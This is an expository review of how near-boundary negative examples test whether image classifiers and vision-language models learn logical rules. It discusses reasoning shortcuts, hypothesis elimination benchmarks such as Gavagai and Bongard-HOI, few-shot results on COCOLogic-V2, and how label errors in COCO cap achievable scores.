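Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If designers train a network only on the correct action, "stop" or "go", without labelling the pedestrians and lights, it can report every pedestrian as a red light and still produce "stop" whenever it should. They call this a reasoning shortcut, because the network predicts the correct labels using concepts that don't have their intended meanings. The shortcut becomes dangerous if someone reuses the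 concepts under another rule. For example, an emergency vehicle allowed to ignore red lights would also ignore pedestrians.

The rule "either Dog or Car" allows similar mistakes. In the table below, the logical layer always applies the correct rule, but two of the three networks output wrong concepts.

| Picture contains | Correct network reports | Network that swaps the names reports | Network that never reports a car reports | Label in all three cases |
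|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog only | dog | car | dog | yes |
| car only | car | dog | dog | yes |
| dog and car | dog and car | dog and car | nothing | no |
| neither | nothing | nothing | nothing | no |

For each of the four kinds of picture, two of the four possible reports lead to the correct label. So 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways of assigning reports to kinds of picture get every label right, but only one of them also gets every report right. No number of photographs labeled only "yes" or "no" for this rule could distinguish that one from the other 15.

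According to Marconato and colleagues, whether such shortcuts occur depends on the structure of the rule, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. Training one network on several tasks can help prevent them. For example, a network that swapped dogs and cars would give correct labels for Either Dog or Car but not for Car Majority, which compares the number of cars with the number of trucks. Labeling the concepts themselves is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive.

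The BEARS method leaves the ambiguity in place. It trains several networks to find different concept assignments that all fit the labels, then averages their predictions. If one network classifies pedestrians as red lights and another classifies red lights as pedestrians, the average is uncertain about both but stays confident about green lights, so a user can tell which concepts not to trust.

### What near-boundary accuracy can tell apart

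We can't identify the cause from a low average score, because rarity, simplicity bias and reliance on context can each produce a classifier that accepts pictures with most of the right objects in the right surroundings.

An inadequate predictor is the easiest cause to identify. For a concept bottleneck model, the tester can keep the concepts and replace the linear second stage with a multilayer one. If near-boundary accuracy rises sharply, the linear stage was a major limitation. If accuracy barely changes, as with CLIP, the main problem is something else.

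A tester can detect reliance on context by comparing photographs of the same near-boundary type in different settings. A classifier that ignores the traffic light will accept a bus both in a busy street and in an empty depot, while one that relies on the busy street will accept only the bus in the street. The average for the type combines both settings, so the tester has to sort the photographs by scene first.

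Test scores can't distinguish the effect of rarity from that of simplicity bias, because both can lead the network to learn the same function. In the formula from Marty and colleagues, the network is less likely to learn the rule when near-boundary cases are rare, which reduces the benefit of learning it, or when the features are complex, which makes it harder to learn. Finding out which matters more requires retraining with more near-boundary negatives, or with the relevant objects made larger or clearer.

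It also helps to measure accuracy on the near-boundary photographs in the training set. A classifier that gets these right but fails on new near-boundary photographs has probably memorised the training examples. If it fails on both, training stopped at the coarse separation.

Near-boundary accuracy can't reveal reasoning shortcuts. All sixteen networks for Either Dog or Car, including the one that never outputs the concept car, score 100 per cent on positives and on both types of near-boundary negative. To detect a shortcut, the tester has to compare the concepts a network outputs with correct annotations, which COCO provides for its object categories.

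## Models that infer a rule from a few images

The classifiers in the previous sections learned each rule from thousands of labeled photographs. A vision-language model can also infer a rule from a few positive and negative examples that a user supplies, then apply it to new images. Near-boundary negatives among the new images test whether the model has found the rule, as before. They can also be included in the examples, where they help the model eliminate rules that would wrongly accept them. If the rule is "contains a traffic light", for instance, a negative example showing a busy street with a bus and no traffic light eliminates both "contains a bus" and "busy street".

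### Hypothesis elimination

Ogata and colleagues write the set of rules that survive the examples as

H = {h ⊆ V(I⁺) : h ≠ ∅, and h ⊈ V(Iⱼ⁻) for every j}

V(I) is the set of attributes in image I, I⁺ is the single positive example, and Iⱼ⁻ is the j-th negative example. Each h is a candidate rule, and a negative example eliminates h if the image contains every attribute in h.

The synthetic images show animals with mismatched skins, such as a horse with snake scales and cow patches. If this horse is the positive example, there are seven candidate rules. The table shows which of them would be ruled out by each of three possible negatives: a squirrel with scales but no patches, a camel with patches but no scales, and a pig with both.

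| Candidate rule | Scaly squirrel | Patched camel | Scaly, patched pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | survives | survives | survives |
| scales | eliminated | survives | eliminated |
| patches | survives | eliminated | eliminated |
| horse and scales | survives | survives | survives |
| horse and patches | survives | survives | survives |
| scales and patches | survives | survives | eliminated |
| horse, scales and patches | survives | survives | survives |

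The squirrel and the camel together leave five candidates, and the pig alone leaves four. Limiting the model to single-attribute rules leaves only "horse" in either case.

If the rule is "horse", all three negatives are near-boundary negatives, because changing the animal to a horse would make each of them a positive. But the pig eliminates three candidates and the others eliminate one each, so the number of steps from the rule boundary is a poor measure of how informative a negative is.

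A model can sometimes classify a new picture without finding the rule. After seeing the pig, it can safely reject a woolly dog without patches, which fits none of the four surviving rules, and accept another scaly, patched horse. But a feathered horse with tiger stripes fits only the rule "horse", so the examples don't determine its label. Ogata and colleagues call a set of examples sufficient for a set of new pictures when every surviving rule gives those pictures the same labels.

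The formula covers only rules that join attributes with "and". If rules could also use "or", "not" and counts, as in COCOLogic-V2, many more candidate rules would remain possible given the same negatives.

### Negatives drawn from a rival rule

Earlier researchers had already chosen negatives based on which rules they eliminate. For *CURI*, Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2020) generated scenes of simple objects and 14,929 rules about them, such as "all objects are blue and have the same size". For each problem, a model received five positive and 20 negative scenes and then classified new ones.

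The positives usually fit other rules too. For example, all five might happen to contain fewer than four objects. Vedantam and colleagues generated hard negatives from a closely related rule that the positives also fit. If that rule were "fewer than four objects", a hard negative could be a scene with two red objects, which fits the related rule but breaks the true one.

The compositionality gap measures how difficult a set of problems is, and it can be computed without testing any network on them. It is the difference between the scores of two ideal learners: a strong oracle that knows all the rules, and a weak oracle that knows only the rules used in training. Each oracle weighs every rule it knows by how well the rule fits the examples, then averages the rules' predictions. The gap is large when a learner has to build new rules out of familiar parts to do well.

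With random negatives, the gap in mean average precision, which measures how well a learner ranks positives above negatives, was smaller by 5.5 ± 1.4 per cent on average. This is probably because a wrong rule from training often gives the right answer on a random scene, so lacking the true rule lowers the weak oracle's score less. Changing only the negatives can therefore make a test of the same rules easier or harder.

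When given a symbolic description of each scene, the best network Vedantam and colleagues trained generally beat the weak oracle but scored far below the strong oracle. On problems with new combinations of properties and counts, it scored below both oracles.

### The same object with another action

*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the help of generated programs, solved 51 of Bongard's original drawn problems, compared with about 47 for the average person. *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) moved the task to photographs of people doing things with objects. Each problem has six positives, six negatives and one new picture to classify. If the positives show people washing dogs, the negatives show people walking or feeding them, so recognising the dog doesn't help. COCO's object lists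 cannot supply near misses like these, which differ from the positives in the relation between person and object.

Amateur human testers got 91.4 per cent right, while guessing would get 50 per cent. The score excludes the 2.5 per cent of test problems that Jiang and colleagues discarded because all three of their testers answered wrongly. Counting those as errors would lower the score to about 89 per cent.

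The best model scored 62.5 per cent, even though its detector had been trained on every action and object in the test. It listed every interaction it detected in the positives, removed any that it also detected in a negative, and took the most common one left as the rule. This applies the formula from the Gavagai Benchmark to noisy perception, so a false detection in a single negative can eliminate the correct rule. If the detector wrongly reports the true interaction in one negative out of ten, the chance of this happening in at least one of the six negatives is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent.

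The best model that learned from the examples alone, without a list of interactions, scored 55.8 per cent. Giving it the correct boxes around people and objects raised its score only to 58.3 per cent.

Later vision-language models did little better at first. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, tested three fairly small models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. They also classified each new picture without the model's language part. They averaged the model's image embeddings of the positives and negatives separately, then chose the class whose average was closer to the new picture's embedding.

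| Model | Its own answers (%) | Closest average embedding (%) | Its own answers after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 52.1 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 57.8 | 62.7 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 |

The untuned models were less accurate than a simple comparison of their own embeddings, so their image encoders had picked up useful differences that their answers did not reflect. Fine-tuning closed much of the gap with human accuracy, and the models stayed accurate on problems with actions and objects absent from training. Some of the gain may come from learning how the problems are built, because a model that has learned that the rule always depends on the action, never the object, has far fewer rules to choose from.

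A wrong rule can fit every example in a problem if none of the negatives rules it out. Wüst and colleagues ran their program search on a problem whose rule was "carry surfboard". The negatives showed people surfing or standing near their boards. In one run, the search returned a program that checks only whether someone is holding something. It classified every example correctly because no negative showed a person holding anything else. A negative showing a person with an umbrella would have ruled it out. The error also wouldn't affect the score on new pictures if they all contained surfboards. Wüst and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to a lack of hard negatives and to ambiguous concepts.

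### Ten rules with 24 photographs each

Steinmann and colleagues made COCOLogic-V2-FS, a small version of their dataset, for models that learn from a few examples. It has the same ten rules, each with eight positives and 16 negatives to learn from. For each rule, 11 to 16 of the negatives are near-boundary, so the examples eliminate far more rival rules than a random selection would. The researchers picked every photograph by hand to make sure the relevant objects are clearly visible and the labels are correct.

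The test has 20 positives and 20 negatives for each rule, and about three quarters of the negatives are near-boundary, so balanced accuracy is much more informative here than on the full dataset.

The vision-language models first saw all 24 labeled photographs and wrote down a rule. They then received that rule with one test photograph at a time and answered yes or no. A wrong answer can come from a wrong rule or from misapplying a correct one.

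Steinmann and colleagues also tested program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples. Gemma 4 31B listed the objects in each photograph, and the search then spent up to 300 seconds combining basic operations on those lists, such as "contains", "count", "and", "not" and "equals". A second version used the correct object lists instead of Gemma's.

| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) | Positives accepted (%) | Negatives rejected (%), implied by the other two |
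|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1 | 56.3 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8 | 78.3 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.4 | 65.6 | 65 |
| Program synthesis, Gemma's object lists | 72.3 | 66.1 | 79 |
| Program synthesis, oracle concepts | 89.2 | 88.4 | 90 |
| Small network, oracle concepts | 62.8 | 59.0 | 67 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 47.0 | 78 |

Claude and Gemini differ by 0.7 points in balanced accuracy, which is well within the variation between runs. Claude wrongly rejects more positives than Gemini, which wrongly accepts more negatives. On near-boundary negatives alone, Claude's accuracy was 80.5 per cent and GPT-5.5's was 74.3 per cent.

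Claude stated the rule for Signal and Ride exactly. For Double Serving, which requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza, it described a related pattern but missed the count. This is probably because a person would think of the first rule more easily. "A traffic light with a vehicle" describes a familiar scene, but few people would describe a table as having exactly two of three kinds of item.

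Searching for a program raised Gemma's balanced accuracy by about 7 points, and replacing its object lists with correct ones added another 17. (The final score is 88.5 per cent in the paper's text and 89.2 in its table.) Perception was thus the larger obstacle for this method, but not the only one. Even with correct lists, the search had trouble finding Single Mode Traffic, which requires exactly one of four kinds of vehicle. Expressing that rule in the available operations takes about seven nested steps, close to the limit of eight.

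The small network received the same correct concepts as the best program search but scored 26 points lower, although a network of this kind had learned nearly every rule from the full dataset. Here the network had only 24 yes-or-no labels, which can distinguish at most 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million. There are vastly more ways to classify photographs by which of COCO's 80 object categories they contain, so many rules fit the same labels, and a learner needs some other basis for choosing among them. The program search considers only combinations of logical operations of limited length, which suits these ten rules, while the network is not built to favor such rules.

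### High scores from answering no

Some of the small trained models seem to do well when judged only on near-boundary negatives. ResNet-50 rejected 74.9 per cent of these, but it also rejected more than half of the positives. Its rejection rate on the near-boundary negatives was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's and far higher than the 40.5 per cent it reached after training on the full dataset.

A concept bottleneck model from the group's earlier work, which computes concepts for each detected object, did barely better than random guessing. It rejected 69.8 per cent of near-boundary negatives and accepted 31.6 per cent of positives. These figures add up to 101.4, compared with 100 for random guessing. One third of the training examples are positives, and a program that accepted a random third of the pictures would get almost the same results, rejecting 66.7 per cent of the negatives and accepting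 33.3 per cent of the positives.

Steinmann and colleagues also attribute the higher near-boundary scores to the small number of photographs. With only 24, a model doesn't learn the coarse separation of positives from far negatives well enough to accept near-boundary negatives consistently.

Averaging accuracy on near-boundary negatives with accuracy on positives corrects for a tendency to answer no. This average is 61 per cent for ResNet-50, 65 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 73 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

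### One positive and a few negatives

Ogata and colleagues built the Gavagai Benchmark to study elimination. The name comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a foreign word, spoken as a rabbit appears, that could mean the rabbit, a part of it or something else in the scene. Each problem has only one positive example, so the model can't narrow down the rule by looking for what several have in common.

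For the synthetic part, the researchers used an image generator to combine eight animal shapes, five skin textures and five patterns. Of the 1,600 images, 1,103 passed a human check. In each problem, a model sees one positive and one to five negatives, then classifies eight new images, two of them positive. Each problem has three versions with the same positive and new images but different negatives, which make the rule depend on shape, texture or pattern. A model that ignores the negatives therefore can't be right in all three versions. When the researchers gave the open models only the positive, or only the negatives, none scored above 0.58 in balanced accuracy.

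There are two kinds of negative. A full-elimination negative, like the scaly, patched pig, differs from the positive only in the attribute that defines the rule. A partial negative, like the squirrel or the camel, shares just one of the irrelevant attributes with the positive, so the model has to combine at least two partial negatives to identify the rule. If the rule is known to be a single attribute, either kind of evidence identifies it completely.

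| Model | Full-elimination negatives | Partial negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.896 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.683 | 0.628 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.711 | 0.621 |

The two commercial models lose little accuracy when they have to combine evidence, while the open models lose more. Misread images don't explain this. When Gemma 4 31B received a correct written description of every image, its balanced accuracy was 0.954 with full-elimination negatives but only 0.717 with partial ones.

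### Telling the model which attributes matter

The prompts used for the scores in that table stated that the images vary in shape, texture and pattern, and that exactly one of these defines the rule. With this information, overall balanced accuracy was 0.886 for Terra and 0.904 for Argon. When the prompt contained only the labeled images, it was 0.714 for Terra and 0.748 for Argon.

Ogata and colleagues take this as evidence that even strong models have difficulty working out which rules to consider. But the prompt supplied two facts at once, and the second changes the correct answer by ruling out combinations such as "horse and scales". Without that fact, a model that always chose combinations would be consistent with the examples. It would still answer no to every new image and score 0.5, because each positive shares only one attribute with the example.

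The researchers gave six open models the two facts one at a time. They also told the models in every prompt in this table that a single hidden rule explains the labels.

| Model | Neither fact | Only one attribute matters | Shape, texture and pattern named | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.590 | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.659 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.631 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.671 |

Naming the attributes helped both models even when combinations were still allowed, which supports the original interpretation. The four other models gained little or nothing from it. The researchers did not run this comparison on Terra or Argon because of the cost, so it is unclear how much each fact contributed to their gains.

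Another way to help models is to structure how they eliminate rules. Ogata and colleagues had a model propose up to five rules, then asked it separately whether each rule was true of each example. A rule earned one point for fitting the positive and one for each negative it did not fit, and the rule with the most points was used to classify the new images. This raised Qwen3-VL 32B from 0.551 to 0.693 without any hint about the attributes, while asking it to reason step by step in a single answer raised it only to 0.595. Counting points is also more forgiving than the strict elimination in Bongard-HOI, because misreading one negative takes a point from the correct rule but does not necessarily eliminate it.

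### Reasoning and perception gaps

A low score on these problems can mean that the model misread the images or that it drew the wrong conclusion from them. To tell the two apart, Ogata and colleagues tested open models in three conditions that replace the images with written attributes:

- Oracle Rule gives the model the correct rule and the correct attributes of the new image.
- Oracle Attributes gives the correct attributes of every image but not the rule.
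- Predicted Attributes gives the attributes that the model itself reported when asked about each image separately.

The reasoning gap is the drop in balanced accuracy from Oracle Rule to Oracle Attributes, a change that removes only the rule. The perception gap is the further drop from Oracle Attributes to Predicted Attributes. Two models with similar scores on the original images fail for opposite reasons.

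| | Qwen3-VL 32B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.659 | 0.617 |
| Oracle Rule | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Oracle Attributes | 0.777 | 0.959 |
| Predicted Attributes | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| Reasoning gap | 0.223 | 0.041 |
| Perception gap | 0.063 | 0.278 |

InternVL almost always infers the rule from a correct description, but it identified texture correctly in only 63 per cent of single images. If its mistakes are independent, it reads the texture correctly in all three images of the smallest problem (a positive, a negative and a new image) a quarter of the time. Qwen identified texture in 91 per cent of images but often failed to infer the rule from correct attributes.

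Measuring the reasoning gap assumes perfect perception, but the perception gap depends on the model's own reasoning. A model that can't reason will answer badly whether the attributes it uses are right or wrong, so its perception gap will be small even if its perception is poor.

Ogata and colleagues therefore added a fairer comparison. They started from the model's own readings and corrected either the attributes or the reasoning. To correct the reasoning, they gave the readings to a program that eliminates rules perfectly. For Qwen, correcting the attributes raised the score from 0.714 to 0.777, and correcting the reasoning raised it to 0.828. Reasoning is still the larger problem, but by less than the original gaps suggest. For InternVL, the corresponding scores were 0.959 and 0.718, which confirms that perception is its main weakness. Reasoning had been the slightly larger gap for Gemma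 4 31B, but in this comparison the model gained more from correct attributes.

Two of the 16 models did worse when given correct written attributes than when given the images themselves, so written attributes don't always make the task easier.

### Newly described species

The second part of the benchmark uses photographs of 297 species, nearly all of them animals, that biologists have formally described since 2025. The model sees one photograph of the new species and three negatives, then decides whether further photographs show the same species. Ogata and colleagues varied how closely the negatives were related to the new species. At the phylum level, the negatives for a new frog might be two fish and a turtle, while at the genus level, the negatives for a new jumping spider are other jumping spiders of the same genus.

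The prompts in this part contained only the labeled images. BioCLIP 2, in the last column, is an image encoder trained on photographs of organisms, and it classifies by similarity alone.

| Closest group shared with the negatives | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Argon | Qwen3-VL 32B | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.826 |
| Class | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| Order | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.763 |
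| Family | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.730 |
| Genus | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.722 | 0.682 |

Terra's balanced accuracy falls by 22 points between the phylum and genus levels. Close relatives should be more useful as negative examples, because they share more with the new species and so rule out more. But the negatives among the new photographs come from the same group as those among the examples, so the test also gets harder. The scores reflect both changes, and measuring either effect would require a study that varied them separately.

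Qwen nearly matches Terra on the species task, although it was far behind on the synthetic images. Similarity is probably a better guide to species than to the synthetic rules, where a new positive shares only one attribute with the example. Three general-purpose image encoders that scored about 0.61 on the synthetic images averaged between 0.72 and 0.76 on the species. The species task therefore seems to depend less on elimination and more on seeing fine detail. Splitting the elimination into separate steps made almost no difference to Qwen's score at the genus level, and it lowered InternVL3.5 38B's score from 0.734 to 0.654.

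The examples may also fail to determine the answer. For the synthetic images, the researchers could list every attribute and check that only one rule fit the examples. Nobody can list all the visible attributes of a spider, and the feature that separates it from its relatives may have no name or may not show in the one positive photograph. A model could then use all the visible information, reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. In three open models, accuracy generally rose as the researchers supplied more negatives, especially at the order, family and genus levels, so three negatives are probably too few to determine the answer to some of these problems.

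## Perception errors, wrong labels and failures to learn the rule

A classifier can follow the traffic light rule and still accept a picture of a street with a bus and no traffic light, because it mistook a street lamp for a traffic light. If COCO's annotators overlooked a traffic light in the background, the classifier can also accept the picture correctly and have its answer counted as a mistake. Neither result shows that the classifier failed to learn the rule.

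Both problems are worse near the boundary, where a single object decides the label. Suppose a classifier applies the rule perfectly but falsely detects any given absent object in 5 per cent of pictures. It will accept 5 per cent of the streets that lack only the traffic light. It will accept a kitchen only if it falsely detects two objects, such as a traffic light and a bus, which happens in 0.25 per cent of pictures if the errors are independent. The same arithmetic applies to annotators who overlook objects.

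### Replacing one part at a time

One way to separate these explanations is to replace part of the system with a perfect substitute and see whether the score recovers. Perception was the obstacle if correct concepts restore the score, while the model had inferred the wrong rule if supplying the correct one restores it. In COCOLogic-V2, replacing a detector's concepts with correct ones nearly doubled near-boundary accuracy, which suggests perception errors. In the Gavagai Benchmark, the same kind of comparison showed that some models mainly misread the images and others mainly drew the wrong conclusion.

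The smallest InternVL3.5 model that Ogata and colleagues tested couldn't reliably apply a rule. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.675 even when they gave it both the correct rule and the correct attributes. Its reasoning gap was small, at 0.099, only because its score was already low before they took the rule away.

The method has a further limit when the predictor is trained, because a predictor trained on perfect concepts is not the same as one trained on noisy concepts. In the earlier example of busy streets with a bus, 80 per cent of the streets have a traffic light. The detector reports a traffic light in 70 per cent of the pictures that have one and 10 per cent of those that don't. A predictor that accepts every such street is right 80 per cent of the time, while one that applies the rule to the detector's reports is right only 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9). Training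 on those reports therefore favors a predictor that ignores the traffic light.

The table shows how many of the streets without a traffic light each predictor would reject.

| Predictor trained on | Tested on the detector's concepts | Tested on correct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| the detector's concepts | 0% | 0% |
| correct concepts | 90% | 100% |

Correct concepts don't help the first predictor, because it never learned that the traffic light matters. Poor perception during training caused this failure to learn the rule, and better perception afterwards can't repair it. The 100-point difference between the top left and bottom right cells therefore doesn't measure the effect of correcting perception after training.

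Steinmann and colleagues trained each predictor on its own encoder's concepts, so they also compared the top left cell with the bottom right. One could fill the other two cells without new training by giving correct concepts to the predictor trained on the detector's output, and the detector's output to the predictor trained on correct concepts.

Wrong labels may also account for some of the gap between the detector and the oracle, since the oracle's concepts contain the same annotation errors as the test labels.

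### Mistakes close to the true boundary

An ordinary network such as ResNet-50 has no list of concepts to replace. An alternative is to measure how difficult each picture is and check whether the network makes its mistakes on the difficult ones. This is hard to do with photographs, so *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses drawings of curves. The task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A list of 1,200 numbers determines each curve's shape, and a program computes the correct label from 100 points along the curve, so the labels contain no annotator errors.

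They estimated a curve's distance from the true boundary in three steps:

1. They changed the curve's numbers slightly, in a direction likely to change the correct label. A second network, trained on a different family of curves, supplied the direction, so that the estimate would be less likely to share the first network's errors.
2. They recomputed the correct label for the altered curve.
3. They repeated this with nine limits on the size of the change, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and took the smallest that changed the correct label.

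The result is an upper bound, because a change in some other direction might have crossed the boundary sooner.

A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these drawings classified 98.75 per cent of new ones correctly. Only 6 per cent of ordinary drawings were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53 per cent of those the network got wrong. These figures imply an error rate of about 11 per cent for drawings this close to the boundary and 0.6 per cent for the rest. Many of the misclassified crossings are also hard for a person to spot.

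This excuses some mistakes. If moving a line very slightly would remove a crossing, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the network hasn't learned what a crossing is. But 47 per cent of the mistakes were outside that distance, and Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that some remained relatively far from the boundary.

It also does not excuse mistakes caused by deliberate changes to the pixels. When Kindermans and Staats made changes that were very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86 per cent, and the new mistakes were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary drawings were. Another network, trained on drawings with random noise, was 92.84 per cent accurate under the same attack, and its mistakes were mostly close to the boundary.

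Perceptual difficulty excuses errors on fewer near-boundary negatives than their name suggests. Two curves that are close in this study also look alike, but two photographs that differ by one literal may look very different. A photograph of a large dog beside a large car is one literal away from a positive for Either Dog or Car, yet both objects are easy to see. Perceptual difficulty would excuse an error if the dog were only a few pixels high in the car's back window.

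For negatives that contain one object too many, a tester could distinguish perception errors from failures to learn the rule by checking whether accuracy depends on the size of the extra object. If the classifier rejects pictures with a large dog and a large car but accepts those with a tiny dog, it is probably failing to detect the tiny dog. If it accepts both, it more likely hasn't learned the rule. Negatives that lack an object need a different check, because a missing traffic light has no size. The tester could look for things the classifier may have mistaken for one, such as street lamps and illuminated signs.

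### Missing and wrong labels in COCO

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes a labelling process designed with the expectation that annotators would overlook objects. Eight workers looked through each photograph for the object categories. A category counted as present if any one of them marked it, and later stages removed false reports. Eight workers then marked the individual objects, each marking up to ten per category. Together, several workers found more categories than any single expert did.

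If each of eight workers independently overlooked an object half the time, all eight would miss it only once in 256 cases. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a traffic light too small for one worker to notice is probably too small for the others.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, the source of the COCOLogic-V2 test set. The number of labeled objects rose by 40 per cent, from 36,781 to 51,487. Experts then checked 600 of the photographs and found that the original labels had missed 13.1 per cent of the visible objects and the new ones 6.1 per cent. The class was wrong for about 4 per cent of objects in both sets of labels.

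The first two results are hard to reconcile, since a 40 per cent rise implies that the original labels lacked more than a quarter of the objects. COCO allows one "crowd" box around a group, such as the spectators at a match, and the new annotators replaced these boxes with one for each person. The experts may have counted fewer of these people as missing, which may explain part of the difference. Most of the other missing objects are small. Of the 16,219 objects with no counterpart in the original labels, only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels high and had at least 80 per cent of the annotators' votes for their class.

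The changes differ greatly between objects that the ten rules use:

| Object | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 361 | 625 | +73% |
| Person | 11,004 | 16,667 | +51% |
| Traffic light | 637 | 831 | +30% |
| Car | 1,932 | 2,404 | +24% |
| Bus | 285 | 294 | +3% |
| Dog | 218 | 208 | −5% |
| Cup | 899 | 736 | −18% |
| Truck | 415 | 330 | −20% |
| Bowl | 626 | 459 | −27% |

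An unlabeled object does not always make a rule's label wrong. If a street has four labeled traffic lights and an unlabeled fifth, the label for Signal and Ride is still correct. For rules that count objects, misses compound as they did for the detector. At a miss rate of 13.1 per cent, annotators would count correctly in only 66 per cent of pictures with three objects.

For rules about presence, a more relevant figure is how often COCO's labels are wrong about whether a photograph contains an object. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) measured this on 500 validation photographs used in POPE, a test that asks vision-language models questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Two people rechecked each answer and agreed on yes, no or ambiguous.

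| COCO's answer | Objects asked about | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | objects labeled in the photograph | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | chosen at random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | common in COCO | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | often found with the labeled objects | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The last row is closest to a near-boundary negative, such as a bus without a traffic light. Its error rate is about seven times that of randomly chosen objects, probably because an object is more likely to be present, and so more likely to have been missed, when the image contains things that usually surround it.

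Correcting the labels can change which model looks best. Averaged over the three versions of POPE, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models, but the models' original scores were all within five points of each other. Penquitt and colleagues found that their new labels hardly changed the ranking of object detectors, although most detectors scored lower on COCO.

### An unlabeled traffic light

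Suppose a photograph shows a bus and, far down the road, a traffic light that no annotator marked. Because of the missing annotation, the picture counts as a near-boundary negative, so a classifier that correctly accepts it loses near-boundary accuracy.

How much this matters depends on how many such pictures there are. The COCOLogic-V2 test set has 35 photographs labeled as having a bus and a traffic light, and 154 labeled as having a bus without one. Let m be the share of bus photographs with a traffic light in which the annotators missed every traffic light. The 35 photographs are then the remaining 1 − m, so the number of hidden positives among the 154 is

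35 × m / (1 − m)

A classifier that is always right accepts the hidden positives, and the test counts each one as an error.

| Share missed (m) | Hidden positives among the 154 | Highest score for a classifier that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 3.9 | 97.5% |
| 25% | 11.7 | 92.4% |
| 50% | 35.0 | 77.3% |

The new annotation includes 831 traffic lights where COCO has 637, which suggests that COCO is missing about 23 per cent of them. The share of photographs in which COCO is missing every traffic light should be lower, because many streets have several lights. A cap above 92 per cent is therefore plausible for this type.

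Wrong labels can't explain most of the failures on COCOLogic-V2. The Mask R-CNN model rejected 48.5 per cent of near-boundary negatives on average. If missing labels alone caused a score that low on the 154 bus photographs, about 79 of them would have to be positives with unlabelled traffic lights. Annotators would then have missed the traffic lights in 69 per cent of the pictures that had them.

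The cap can be much lower for other types. In general it is

1 − (P / N) × m / (1 − m)

where P is the number of photographs labeled as the positive variant and N is the number labeled as the near-boundary type. Personal Transport requires a person, and a bicycle or a car but not both. The test set has about 77 photographs labeled as having a person and a bicycle, and only 20 with a bicycle but no person or car. If annotators overlooked the only person in just 5 per cent of the pictures with a bicycle and a person, four of those 20 would be positives, and the cap would be 80 per cent.

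Near-boundary types with an extra object depend on COCO's "yes" labels, which are less reliable than its "no" labels. The rule Either Dog or Car has 19 test photographs labeled as having both. If each "yes" were wrong 9.3 per cent of the time, exactly one of the two labels would be wrong in 17 per cent of these photographs. About three of the 19 would then be positives. The true number is probably smaller, since dogs and cars are easier to recognise than many COCO objects.

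These caps apply to a classifier that is always right, and a trained classifier can exceed them by learning the annotators' habits. If annotators routinely left out distant traffic lights, a classifier trained on their labels might learn to ignore them too. It would then agree with the test labels more often than a perfect classifier.

Label errors also make up a growing share of apparent mistakes as models improve. *DASH* (2025) found a large amount of label noise among the few remaining false positives on POPE and concluded that the test was saturated. *TIDE* (2020) examined the top 100 errors of each kind that a Mask R-CNN detector made on COCO. For one kind of error, 36 of the 100 involved a bad annotation, such as a wrong class or a missing object.

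A tester can find many wrong labels by rechecking a model's most confident mistakes. When Penquitt and colleagues ranked a detector's apparent false positives on COCO by confidence and chose the best cut-off, 38 per cent of those above it were label errors, and these made up about half of all the label errors. But correcting labels only where the model was marked wrong can raise its score and never lower it. The tester also needs to recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct, because some of these may agree with a wrong label.

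### Human scores and hand-picked photographs

A human baseline measures the effect of poor visibility and wrong labels together. The tester tells people the rule, shows them the near-boundary photographs and counts how often their answers match the labels. If 95 per cent of the answers match, poor visibility and wrong labels can account for only about five points of a model's shortfall, provided that people don't make the same mistakes as the original annotators. The human score of 91.4 per cent on Bongard-HOI is harder to interpret this way, because the participants also had to infer the rule.

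The wording of the question also affects how many objects people miss. In *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019), annotators named aloud the objects they saw in COCO photographs. Their average recall per class was about 82 per cent, similar to that of the method COCO had used, and it was lower in cluttered pictures with more than three classes. The paper suggests that asking about each object explicitly can help people find small ones. People who know that the rule involves a traffic light will look for one, so they should miss fewer traffic lights than people who list what they see.

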